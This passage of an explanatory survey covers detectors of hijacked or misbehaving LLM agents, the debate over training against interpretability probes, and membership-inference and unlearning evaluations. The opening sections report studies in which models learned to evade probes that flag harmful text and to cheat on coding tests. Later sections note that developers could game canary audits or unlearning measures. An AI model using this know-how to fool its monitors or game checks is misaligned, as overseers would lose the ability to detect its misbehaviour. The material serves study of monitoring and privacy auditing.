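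A detector's threshold needs checking even when training has not affected the detector. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested AlignmentCheck, a publicly released monitor, on runs of AI agents that an attacker might have taken over. AlignmentCheck had not been trained on either of the two benchmarks used, and its AUROC was 0.93. But taking its threshold from one benchmark instead of the other changed the share of attacks it caught by 7.5 percentage points and its false-alarm rate by 6.4 points.

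If misbehaviour is rare, a verifier can have people review the highest-scoring 1% of the finished model's outputs instead of relying on an old threshold. This requires far fewer labels than refitting a probe, and it works as well in the middle row of the table as in the first. It does much worse in the last row because most of the highest-scoring outputs there are honest.

In Aether Research's runs, the detectors that failed did so gradually, so a verifier who checks them several times during training has a better chance of stopping a bad run early. But if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the held-out detector's results look good, that detector is no longer held out. Checking repeatedly against the same test set also makes the results less statistically reliable.

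### Should developers ever train on a model's internals?

Some people in AI safety think such detectors stay trustworthy only if developers never use a model's internals as a training signal. Steven Byrnes quotes two statements of this view in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". He argued that developers should train only on the final output because they need those tools to find out when a model is misbehaving.

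The case for banning training on activations is that auditors need them as a last check. If training on outputs produces a model that only looks good, an auditor can still examine its chain of thought and then its activations. But if the developer has trained on the activations too, an auditor who finds nothing wrong there has no deeper layer to examine. Wrongly using the technique is also worse than wrongly avoiding it, because it may destroy the evidence that would have revealed the mistake, whereas avoiding it gives up one training method among many.

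Nanda answers that all training applies pressure to some imperfect proxy for good behaviour. He sees no principle that makes this acceptable for outputs but not for internals, so whether to train on internals is an open empirical question. Doing so might also let developers specify things they can't specify through outputs, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognized a test. He also doubts that keeping detectors out of training protects much yet, because he knows of no lie detector that he trusts.

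People who would permit the technique usually attach a condition. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose version Aether Research endorses, would require the developer to keep some test that training never uses, and not to train on anything remotely similar to it. This is more demanding than it sounds, because a probe and a language model that reads text do not look similar, yet in Aether Research's runs training against one degraded the other.

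Some evidence counts against an absolute ban on training against probes. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the Zurich and Tübingen group trained Qwen3-14B against continuously updated dishonesty probes. Its honesty score under pressure to lie, as graded by a separate language model, rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, and its answers stayed coherent. The results for harmfulness were less clear, because the models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests and a large share of their responses was disrupted text. Some of the drop in harmfulness therefore came from unusable answers.

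### Is the feature harder to change than the misbehaviour?

Nanda also offers an argument for why such experiments can have different results. Gradient descent tends to take the easiest route to a lower loss. If a model can lower its loss only by fooling the detector, the detector has to withstand every method training can find. If the model could also lower its loss by behaving properly, the detector only needs to be harder to fool than the good behaviour is to learn. So the developer should ask whether the feature the detector measures is harder to change than the misbehaviour.

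Experiments at both extremes fit this argument. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for producing harmful text that a probe did not flag, so honest behaviour could not earn a high reward. The models learned to evade the probe. About 30% of the effect remained when they fed identical text through the original and trained models, so the activations had changed as well as the words. Taufeeque and colleagues used a coding task that had honest solutions. Stronger penalties for suspicious detector scores and for drifting from the original model made honesty much more likely in all four models. With both penalties high enough, the honest models passed as many tests as models trained with no incentive to cheat.

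The argument is hard to apply in practice because nobody can yet measure the two difficulties before training. They can also change as models become more capable, since a later model may easily find a trick that an earlier one never found.

Byrnes agrees with the ban for straightforward training of language models, unless interpretability one day becomes good enough to catch every bad thought. He makes an exception for systems modelled on the human brain, in which beliefs and desires are separate and learn in different ways. An interpretability tool would read the beliefs and influence the reward, but the reward would directly update only the desires, so it would not directly make the beliefs harder to read. He calls this approach worth studying but does not call it safe. If the system happened to follow a plan it already had for deceiving people without the tool detecting it, the reward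 would still reinforce that plan.

### Probes as rewards

Language models don't have this separation, but reinforcement learning provides a weaker version of it. The company Goodfire proposed using that version in February 2026, in the middle of the dispute, and Nanda wrote his defence partly in response to criticism of the company. The researchers in Zurich and Tübingen sent gradients through the probe, so each update contained information about how to change the activations that the probe read. In standard reinforcement learning, the model writes a text y, receives a reward R(y), and changes its parameters θ in the direction

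$$E\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big],$$

where π_θ(y) is the probability that the model writes y. The probe affects only the number R(y). As in Wehner and Fritz's DPO runs, no gradient passes through it, so the update cannot show the model how to write the same text with different activations.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used this method to reduce false factual claims by Google's Gemma-3-12B. Some probes located claims and estimated whether they were false. The model could then correct or retract each suspect claim, and other probes scored the result using a frozen copy of the original model that read the trained model's text. The researchers multiplied these scores by ratings for legibility and relevance so that strange text could not earn a high reward.

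False claims fell by 58%, but only 10 points of that came from the trained model being less prone to make them. The corrections themselves accounted for another 13 points, and 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made it more careful afterwards. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, the original model made about 31% fewer false claims.

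The reward probes still worked after training. When Prasad and colleagues used them to choose the best of 32 corrections, the success rate was essentially the same whether the probes read the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's, though they compared the two on only one training run. After training, the probes that flagged false claims caught 56% of them, and 85% of their flags were right. Without the same figures from before training, it is hard to say whether these probes had degraded.

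In its *Features as Rewards* announcement, Goodfire concludes that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. The experiment doesn't really test this, because the reward came from a frozen copy of the model, so the trained model could gain nothing by changing its own representations. The result does suggest that the model didn't find text that fooled the probes within 360 training steps. Even that depends on the grader, since the same Gemini-based process labelled the probes' training data and judged the final outputs. A false claim that this process tends to accept could have passed both the probes and the final grading, although the researchers did check samples by hand. They acknowledge that more optimization might change the outcome, and they call the result a first data point.

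Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another, so that auditing remains possible. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly. Tests before release can use slower methods, such as AI agents that investigate a model's internals. The essay acknowledges that all such tools may share assumptions about how networks represent things, which limits how independent they can be. Those shared assumptions belong in C in the simple model above.

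Developers could measure the remaining risk directly by estimating how often the held-out detector misses a cheating model when a training run produces one. Aether Research suggests this figure, which would be more useful to a verifier than the average loss of d′. A developer would have to produce cheating models on purpose, by training them against the same detectors as the real model. Even if the held-out detector caught all of 20 cheating models, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

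## What does a low membership inference rate show?

A membership inference attack (MIA) may have a low success rate because the model reveals little about whose data it was trained on, because the attack is weak, or because the tester averaged a few exposed people with many safe ones. Developers often cite a low rate as evidence for the first explanation.

### From a loss threshold to LiRA

The simplest attack guesses "member" whenever the model's loss on a record is below a single threshold used for all records. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that the ratio of test loss to training loss closely tracks the success of a much stronger attack, and proposes the ratio as a low-compute way to monitor risk. But the ratio uses average losses, so one fully exposed record among 50,000 would barely change it.

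An attacker also needs to know what a member's output typically looks like. In 2017 Shokri and colleagues introduced *shadow models* for this purpose. The attacker trains several models on similar data. Because the attacker knows which records each model was trained on, they can fit a classifier that separates outputs on members from outputs on non-members. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) calls this a population attack because the attacker uses the same classifier for every record.

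A single threshold for all records works badly because some records are much harder to learn than others. Suppose a model gives an ordinary cat photo's correct label a probability of 98% if it wasn't trained on the photo and 99.9% if it was. For a mislabelled photo, the probability of the wrong label is 2% without training on it and 90% with training. If the target model gives that wrong label 80%, a single threshold ranks the photo as less likely to be a member than a cat photo the model never saw, even though 80% is very strong evidence that the mislabelled photo is a member.

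The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, makes the comparison separately for each record. The attacker trains some shadow models with the record and others without it. For each model, the attacker converts the probability p of the record's label into the score ln(p/(1 − p)), which is roughly normally distributed across models. The attacker then fits one Gaussian to the "in" scores and another to the "out" scores, and compares how well each explains the target model's score s:

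$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal N(s;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal N(s;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}.$$

If Λ exceeds a threshold, the guess is "member". For the mislabelled photo, the mean score is 2.2 if the photo is a member and −3.9 if it isn't, and the target's 80% confidence becomes a score of 1.4. With standard deviations of 1, that score is about 800,000 times as likely if the photo is a member as if it isn't.

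If both Gaussians were exactly right, no other test based on this score could identify more members at the same false-positive rate. This guarantee does not cover tests that use other outputs of the model. A version that takes less compute, *offline* LiRA, needs no shadow models trained on the record, as *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) explains. It fits only the "out" Gaussian and flags records on which the target model's confidence is unusually high.

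### One exposed person among 50,000

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) points out that the measure Carlini and colleagues prefer, the true-positive rate (TPR) at a low false-positive rate (FPR), is still an average over a population.

Their extreme example is a "name-and-shame" mechanism, which outputs 1 if one particular person's record was in the training data and 0 otherwise. That person has no privacy at all, while everyone else has complete privacy. Yet any attack that a tester evaluates over a whole dataset D of members and non-members satisfies

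$$\text{TPR} \le \text{FPR} + \frac{1}{|D|}.$$

The output names one person and reveals nothing about the others, so an attacker flags members among the others no more often than non-members. The named person adds at most one correct guess. With 50,000 records and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate cannot exceed 0.102%, which is close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing. A developer could bring it even closer by adding more records that the output reveals nothing about.

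Real models show a milder form of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues ran LiRA on all 50,000 training and non-training photos from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes, and found a TPR of 4% at 0.1% FPR. They then trained 20,000 models on random halves of the data and set a separate threshold for each photo, so that the attack wrongly flagged that photo in at most 0.1% of the models trained without it. The TPR for the most exposed photo was 99.9%. The most exposed photos included people labelled "truck", a bird on a car and a boat on land.

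### 500 canaries and 64 models

Few auditors can afford to train 20,000 models. Measuring a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% takes far more than 1,000 guesses about non-members, but those guesses can come from many records instead of many models. Aerni and colleagues planted 500 canaries, examples whose effect on a model they could measure later, and trained only 64 models. Each canary went into the training data of a random half of the models, and the other 49,500 photos went into all of them. Each model served as the target once, with the other 63 as shadow models. This gives 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% allows 16 false alarms.

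The canaries have to be about as exposed as the most exposed real record. The 500 most exposed real photos fell short, with a combined true positive rate of only 63%, because exposure falls quickly down the ranking. Photos with random wrong labels came close to the 99.9% rate of the most exposed real photo.

Random labels also stop the model from using some canaries to learn others. If all the canaries were photos of boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land and could then label each photo correctly with less memorization.

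### Five defences under adapted attacks

Aerni and colleagues used this design to test five defences, each tuned to keep at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They adapted the attack or the canaries to a defence when they saw a reason to.

| Defence | How it is meant to protect members | Canaries | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Randomizes the confidence scores but keeps the order of the classes | Wrong labels | Roughly 30% to 70% |
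| RelaxLoss | Stops the training loss from falling below a set level | Wrong labels | Roughly 30% to 70% |
| DFKD | Trains the released model only on synthetic images | Wrong labels | 72% |
| SELENA | Trains the released model on predictions from models that had not seen the photo | Wrong labels, plus a duplicate photo | 53% |
| Self-supervised learning | Learns image features without using labels | Photos from another dataset | Up to 65% |

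These rates were between 2 and more than 50 times as high as those for random photos. The defences also ranked differently. DFKD looked like one of the most private over the whole population but was the second worst on canaries. Some earlier work had argued that DFKD was private because its synthetic images did not look like the training photos.

SELENA came with a proof that querying the model on a photo reveals nothing about whether that photo was in the training data. The proof does not cover how one photo affects the predictions for another. If a mislabelled photo has a near-duplicate in the training data, its wrong label can reach the released model through predictions on the duplicate. The attack had a TPR of 13.8% with mislabelled canaries alone. Adding duplicates raised it to 52.7%, about the most the design allowed, because each duplicate was present only half the time. When the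 duplicates were always present, the attack was nearly perfect.

HAMP illustrates *confidence masking*, in which a developer changes the scores that users see. Standard LiRA, which depends on those scores, had a TPR of only 2.1% over the population. But the change happens after training, so whatever the model memorized remains in its parameters and can affect its other outputs. Aerni and colleagues ignored the scores and checked only whether the model correctly labelled 18 slightly altered copies of a photo, which nearly tripled the TPR. A low rate against a masked model is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who uses other outputs, and even weaker evidence about one who has the parameters.

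Standard LiRA failed against self-supervised learning, even without masking. Most of the memorization occurs in an encoder trained without labels, so the final classifier's loss contains little of the membership signal. An attack on the encoder's training loss tripled the true positive rate but required direct access to the encoder.

Aerni and colleagues left out some well-known defences because others had already circumvented them. One of these was Nasr and colleagues' adversarial training.

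All these results come from one dataset of small images. Aerni and colleagues do not claim that their attacks are the best possible, so the true leaks may be larger.

### An auditor inside the unlearning algorithm

Machine unlearning has a similar problem, because developers commonly use MIAs to show that a model has forgotten the forget set. Tu, Hu and Ma (2025) criticize existing MIA-based measures for lacking a theoretical basis in *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*.

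Di, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Unlearning*, made the attack part of the unlearning objective. An auditor trains a classifier a to distinguish the model's outputs on the forget set from its outputs on test examples. The developer chooses the model's parameters θ in the knowledge that the auditor will respond with the best available classifier:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) + \alpha\, M_{\text{val}}\big(\theta, a^*(\theta)\big), \qquad a^*(\theta) \in \arg\max_a M_{\text{train}}(\theta, a).$$

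L_retain is the model's error on the data it should keep, M is the auditor's success, and α is the weight on M. The auditor trains on some of the outputs and is scored on the rest. The problem is called *bilevel* because the developer's objective contains the solution to the auditor's optimization problem.

Di and colleagues calculate how the auditor's best classifier would change if the model changed slightly, and include this in the gradient, rather than alternating between attack and model as Nasr and colleagues did. This calculation is possible because the auditor is a linear support vector machine, whose optimality conditions are differentiable equations. The computation required grows with the cube of the size of the auditor's optimization problem.

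The experiments removed a random 10% of the training photos from a CIFAR-10 model and 5% from a model trained on SVHN, a dataset of house number photos. The table compares the results with those of retain models trained from scratch.

| | CIFAR-10, retain model | CIFAR-10, unlearned | SVHN, retain model | SVHN, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's accuracy | 50.7% | 52.0% | 52.5% | 50.1% |
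| KS distance, forget and test losses | 0.026 | 0.048 | 0.031 | 0.059 |
| Wasserstein distance, same losses | 0.031 | 0.156 | 0.069 | 0.019 |
| Accuracy on forget set | 92.3% | 93.5% | 95.3% | 95.6% |
| Accuracy on test set | 92.9% | 89.4% | 96.1% | 95.8% |
| Minutes of computation | 14.9 | 1.5 | 20.5 | 3.2 |

The method was fast and brought the auditor close to chance. But on CIFAR-10, a much simpler method that retrains briefly on random labels did almost as well, at 52.2%. The unlearned model was also 4.1 points more accurate on the photos it was supposed to have forgotten than on test photos, while the retain model was slightly less accurate on the photos to be forgotten. A verifier could notice this gap without running a membership inference attack.

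Di and colleagues refitted the support vector machine to the finished model, but their only checks beyond linear classifiers were simple comparisons of accuracy and of losses. They did not run per-example attacks such as LiRA and left neural network attacks to future work. Their low rates are therefore evidence about linear classifiers that treat every photo alike. An attacker who knows how hard each photo is to learn might do considerably better.

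### A rate can also be too low

On SVHN, the auditor was right 50.1% of the time against the unlearned model and 52.5% against the retain model. The gap is about four times the standard deviation between runs. An unlearned model should match the retain model, so a rate below the retain model's is a sign of the removal, even though developers often treat 50% as the ideal.

The difference is much larger when a developer removes a whole class. A CIFAR-10 model that has never seen one of the ten classes gets every photo in that class wrong, so the auditor can separate those photos from the test photos 99.4% of the time. A developer who pushed this figure down to 50% would produce a model quite unlike the retain model.

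The same error can occur with a single record. Suppose that retain models' scores for a record have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that unlearning has lowered the mean to −3. An attack that tests for unusually high confidence, such as offline LiRA, does not detect the record. But someone who compares the two distributions can tell 93% of the time which kind of model produced a given score.

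Hayes and colleagues built this comparison into an attack called U-LiRA. For each record, one group of shadow models trains on it and then unlearns it, while the other group never trains on it. The attack uses the likelihood ratio between the two groups to detect a difference in either direction.

Researchers fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 language model on data that included 100 random strings, then unlearned the strings. After two passes of unlearning, the model's losses on the strings largely matched those of models that had never seen them, and the accuracy of U-LiRA, a membership inference attack, dropped sharply. Further unlearning made the losses abnormally high, and by the tenth pass the strings were as easy to identify as before unlearning. But when the model unlearned invented personal information, its losses moved only slowly toward those of models that had never seen the information,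 and U-LiRA was still nearly 80% accurate after ten passes.

They also tested image classifiers, on which a population attack was right 78% of the time before unlearning. The two best unlearning methods reduced this below 55%. Against the same two methods, U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times the population attack's, even though the population attack could train on labelled outputs from the target model and U-LiRA could not. The methods ranked in a similar order under both attacks. An attack that takes little compute may therefore be good enough to choose between unlearning methods, but it would make the chosen one look safer than it is.

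Hayes and colleagues also tried optimizing against U-LiRA. They stopped unlearning each random string once its probability had fallen to the average for models that never saw it. U-LiRA was still more than 75% accurate, because unlearning the other strings kept lowering the probability of those they had already stopped unlearning. This was a simple attempt in one setting, so it doesn't show that a more determined developer would fail.

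A developer optimizing against U-LiRA might exploit its assumption that scores are Gaussian. In an artificial example, the scores after unlearning fell into two clusters but had nearly the same overall mean and variance as the retain models' scores. U-LiRA was right only 58% of the time. Replacing the Gaussian with a flexible estimate of the distribution raised accuracy to nearly 80%. For one real photo, the same change raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%. A verifier should therefore refit the distribution's shape as well as its mean and variance.

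An audit of the forget set alone can also miss harm to people whose data remain. In Hayes and colleagues' image experiments, one method made nearly 70% of the retained photos they examined easier to identify. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect after full retraining, with the share of retained CIFAR-10 photos that an older attack recognized as members rising from 80% to 91%. That share is a true-positive rate, and without the false-positive rate we can't rule out that it rose simply because the attack guessed "member" more often.

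*Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect a real effect when an attacker can query the model both before and after unlearning. Predictions change less on retained photos than on photos the model never saw, because it has memorized the retained ones. Both of these newer attacks use one rule for the whole population, so they may understate the risk to the most exposed records. Fu and colleagues also describe RULI, a recent per-example attack that measures how well unlearning worked and how much privacy risk remains.

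### The limit that differential privacy sets

Differential privacy (DP) limits every attack at once, including attacks that nobody has invented. A training algorithm has (ε, δ)-DP if, for any dataset, adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any set of outcomes to at most e^ε times its previous value, plus δ. Let the outcome be that an attacker guesses "member". Its probability is the TPR if the record is in the data and the FPR if it is not, so

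$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta.$$

At ε = 1, δ = 0 and an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR is at most 0.27%. As Aerni and colleagues stress, these rates refer to repeated training runs with a fixed dataset and a fixed record, so the bound applies to the most exposed person as well as the average one. The name-and-shame mechanism has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of zero for its victim, so it satisfies differential privacy only if δ = 1.

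δ has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. A mechanism that publishes one randomly chosen record out of 50,000 satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/50,000, although it always exposes somebody.

The usual algorithm, DP-SGD, limits how much each example can affect a training step and then adds noise. The bound follows from the algorithm, so it holds however the developer optimizes, provided they run DP-SGD. A verifier still needs evidence that they did. A strong guarantee requires a lot of noise, which reduces the model's accuracy.

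A verifier can also use the inequality in reverse, which is called *DP auditing*. If an attack achieves a certain TPR and FPR, then

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

With δ = 0, a TPR of 10% at an FPR of 0.1% implies that ε is at least ln 100, or about 4.6, so a developer's claim that ε = 1 would be false.

That figure does not account for sampling error. Suppose the attack flags 1,000 of 10,000 members and 10 of 10,000 non-members, with independent guesses and a threshold fixed in advance. The verifier can then say with 95% confidence only that ε is at least 3.9. If the attack instead flags 100 of 1,000 members and 1 of 1,000 non-members, the lower bound drops to 2.7.

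Sample size also limits the lower bound on ε that even a perfect attack can establish. If an attack guesses correctly for all of 16,000 members and 16,000 non-members, the audit shows only that ε is at least about 8.4. An audit gives only a lower bound, so no result can confirm that ε is small.

Aerni and colleagues also tested DP-SGD with so little noise that it gave no meaningful formal guarantee. One version reached 91% accuracy with ε above 100 million, when even ε = 7 allows a TPR of 99.9% at an FPR of 0.1%. Even so, attacks on the other defences with similar accuracy had a TPR at least 5.5 times as high. When Aerni and colleagues raised DP-SGD's accuracy to about 92%, it no longer gave reasonable protection. The low TPR at 91% accuracy is useful to a developer who wants a practical defence, but a verifier should treat it like any other low attack rate, since a better attack might succeed.

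### When the developer can recognize the canaries

A canary audit assumes that the developer treats canaries like any other data. But the random labels, random strings and photos from other datasets that make canaries effective also make them easy to spot. A developer who recognizes them can leave them out of training. The auditor would still count them as members, and the attack would do no better than chance on them, however much the model had memorized about real people.

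If the developer removes a share r of the canaries, the measured rate becomes roughly

$$(1 - r)\,\text{TPR} + r\,\text{FPR}.$$

If the actual true positive rate (TPR) is 65% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, removing 90% of the canaries from the training data lowers the measured TPR to 6.6%. Removing all of them lowers it to 0.1%, the same as random guessing. Ordinary data cleaning can have this effect without any intent to deceive, because it often removes duplicates and examples with suspicious labels.

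A high rate on canaries is still evidence of a leak even if the developer could recognize them, because removing canaries would only have lowered the rate. A low rate is harder to interpret, because the developer may have removed the canaries, or they may have been the wrong kind for the model. In the self-supervised models, the final classifier learned the wrong labels of only 1.3% of the mislabelled canaries, although the encoder had memorized many unusual photos.

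An audit can remain accurate after a developer removes its canaries. CIFAR-10 contains real photos with wrong labels, which are among the records most exposed to membership inference. A filter that removes every mislabelled photo from the training set, whether real or planted as a canary, also protects the real ones, so the low rate is accurate for that kind of record. The rate becomes misleading when the developer can distinguish the canaries from the real records they are meant to represent.

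## Which measures of unlearning hold up when the model is changed afterwards?

Membership attacks test a model as the developer delivered it. A verifier who has the weights can also alter the model before measuring it, which can reveal knowledge that unlearning has only suppressed. A model trained to answer "I don't know" about an author may still store every fact about her, and a small change to the weights can bring those facts back into its answers.

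One such change is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Suppose the stored values must be multiples of 0.1, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.28. Both round to 0.3, so quantization undoes that change. Quantization adds no information about the forget set, so any knowledge that appears afterwards must have been in the model already.

A relearning test trains the unlearned model briefly on the forget set. If the knowledge was only suppressed, it should return within a few steps. But this training also teaches the facts to a model that never knew them, so the result means little without the same test on a retain model, which was trained without the forget set.

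### Sixty models with a known history

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) uses both alterations to evaluate 12 measures of unlearning on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors, with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Thirty models learned the facts about all 200 authors, and another 30 never saw the facts about the 20 to be forgotten. The 30 models in each group came from combining three versions of the data, five learning rates and two stopping points. Some models in the first group learned the facts from paraphrases or biographies. Some in the second trained on wrong answers to the same questions, or on biographies of celebrities. A measure that responds to the format of the text instead of the facts will therefore do badly.

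A measure's *faithfulness* is its AUROC for separating the two groups. Dorna and colleagues also recorded the threshold that classified the 60 models most accurately.

They tested *robustness* on roughly 400 other models, which they had unlearned with eight methods. Let m be a model's score before the alteration and m′ its score afterwards, where a higher score means more knowledge. Robustness to quantization (Q) and to relearning (R) are

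$$Q = \min\!\Big(\frac{m}{m'},\,1\Big), \qquad R = \min\!\Big(\frac{m'_{\text{ret}} - m_{\text{ret}}}{m'_{\text{unl}} - m_{\text{unl}}},\,1\Big),$$

where "ret" marks a retain model and "unl" an unlearned one. If quantization to four bits raises a score from 0.2 to 0.4, Q is 0.5. If one pass through the forget set raises the unlearned model's score by 0.3 and the retain model's by 0.1, R is 0.33.

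For each measure, Dorna and colleagues excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness and models that scored above the measure's threshold, which meant they did not count as unlearned. They kept the rest because a verifier might wrongly accept a model that is still useful and appears unlearned. They therefore calculated each measure's robustness from a different set of models.

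| Measure | Faithfulness | Quantization (Q) | Relearning (R) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Exact Memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Loss-based MIA | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The last column is the harmonic mean of Q and R, which is low if either is low. Extraction Strength, the best measure overall, depends on how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. If it needs the first 5 words of a 20-word answer, the score is 0.75. Exact Memorization is the share of words the model predicts correctly when given the correct preceding words.

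Truth Ratio was best at separating models with a known history, but it passed many models that regained the facts much faster than a retain model could learn them. The loss-based membership attack was nearly as faithful but did worst under quantization. Unlearning that went too far may explain part of that poor result. If the attack's AUROC rises from 0.2 to 0.4, Q is only 0.5, even though the AUROC has moved closer to the value expected of a model that never saw the data, which is also 0.5.

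Dorna and colleagues recommend these tests for a final audit before release, because they require extra computation and access to the weights, which an auditor may not have.

### Reading one model's activations with another

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, looked for a score that could test unlearning without altering the unlearned model. *Activation patching* copies the activations at one layer of a model into another model while both process the same text. Their Unlearning Depth Score uses the original model, which still contains the facts, to decode the unlearned model's activations.

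The calculation starts with a baseline. At each layer l, they copy the retain model's activations into the original model and record how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls. Call this drop Δ_ret. A large drop means that the original model stores something at that layer which the retain model lacks. They then repeat the step with the unlearned model's activations to get Δ_unl. If the facts are gone, the two drops should be about equal. If the facts are intact, Δ_unl should be near zero. The score for one question is

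$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_{\text{ret},l}\,\cdot\,\text{clip}\big(\Delta_{\text{unl},l}/\Delta_{\text{ret},l},\,0,\,1\big)}{\sum_l \Delta_{\text{ret},l}},$$

where the sums cover only layers with a baseline drop above 0.05, and "clip" limits the ratio to the range from 0 to 1. With baseline drops of 1.0 and 0.5 at two layers, and drops of 0.2 and 0.5 for the unlearned model, the score is 0.7/1.5, or 0.47. Models that had never seen half of the forget set scored between 0.46 and 0.50, which is about right.

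In a comparison of 20 measures on 150 unlearned models, this score had the highest faithfulness (0.97) and robustness (0.93). It also revealed shallow unlearning in one model that had learned to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forgotten authors. That model scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on names, book titles and everything else, so most of the facts were still in the model.

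Because of the clipping, a model whose unlearning went too far, leaving it more different from the retain model than it should be, still scores 1. Computing the score also requires a retain model, which a verifier may not have. Without one, Lee and colleagues could still rank the 150 models in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.994), but the scores no longer had a fixed scale.

### Why the rankings differ

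A third study, *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), scored 13 measures on LLaVA, a seven-billion-parameter model that processes images as well as text. The KS test, which compares a model's truth ratios with a retain model's, was the most faithful at 0.99, but its robustness was 0.80. Truth Ratio was less faithful, at 0.81, but more robust, at 0.996. BLEU, which counts the word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer, ranked first overall.

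Truth Ratio and the loss-based attack appear in all three studies, with very different results.

| | Dorna and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Ratio: faithfulness | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Truth Ratio: quantization | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Truth Ratio: relearning | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Loss-based MIA: faithfulness | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Loss-based MIA: quantization | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
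| Loss-based MIA: relearning | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the formulas. Dorna and colleagues penalize a score only for rising too much. Lee and colleagues also penalize falls, because quantization can garble a model's answers and so lower a score without removing any knowledge. Their formula for quantization is

$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m' - m|}{m' + m},$$

and the one for relearning has the same form, with the two models' changes in place of m and m′. A fall from 0.4 to 0.2 gives a Q of 1 under the old formula and 0.67 under the new one. But a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 gives 0.5 under the old formula and, again, 0.67 under the new one, so the new formula is more lenient about knowledge that comes back.

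That leniency can raise an average Q of 0.48 to at most 0.65, but the loss-based attack's Q rose to 0.94, so the rest of the difference must come from the models. Dorna and colleagues quantized only models that they had unlearned at a low learning rate. A low learning rate makes smaller changes to the weights, which quantization rounds away most easily, so their test was probably harder.

Chen and colleagues apply the quantization formula to an inverted score, 1 − m, which makes the result much less sensitive to changes in m. If m doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, applying the formula to m gives 0.5. The inverted score falls from 0.95 to 0.90, so the formula gives 0.95. The inversion cancels out in the relearning formula, so it can't explain why Truth Ratio scores 0.99 there. A likelier reason is that there was little to relearn. In the same paper's comparison of unlearning methods, a model trained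 on the forget set correctly filled in 13.5% of the blanks about it, compared with 12.5% for a retain model.

A robustness score therefore depends on the measure, the formula and the set of models, so a verifier can't apply it to a new setting. Still, Extraction Strength did well in both text studies, and Truth Ratio did badly under relearning in both.

### Models that happen to pass

These studies took models from ordinary unlearning methods and kept the ones that passed the measure under evaluation. None set out to train models to pass it, which a developer who knows the measure could do. For example, a model that recites every answer it was meant to forget, but gets only the last word of each wrong, has an Extraction Strength near zero. A developer could also include the Unlearning Depth Score in the training objective, because the original model that reads the activations never changes.

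There is some indirect evidence about what happens when developers optimize against these measures. Several of the unlearning methods raise the model's loss on the forget set, so loss and answer probability were close to being training targets. In Dorna and colleagues' results, quantization disrupted the measures based on these two quantities most, as one would expect if training had lowered the measures without removing the knowledge. Lee and colleagues' quantization results show the same pattern, but much more weakly. Answer probability scored 0.92 and the loss-based attack 0.94, while Extraction Strength, Exact Memorization and Truth Ratio scored between 0.97 and 1.00.

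Dorna and colleagues also gave each method 27 attempts and picked the one with the best combination of low memorization and general usefulness. They scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the results of four membership attacks on the chosen model matched those on a retain model. The original model scored 0.10 before unlearning, and the chosen models for four of the eight methods scored lower. One of these methods, GradDiff, scored 0.003. It ranked first on the selection criteria but last when the membership attacks were also counted, because it had pushed memorization far below the retain model's level, which made the removal easy to detect.

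### Training a model to resist relearning

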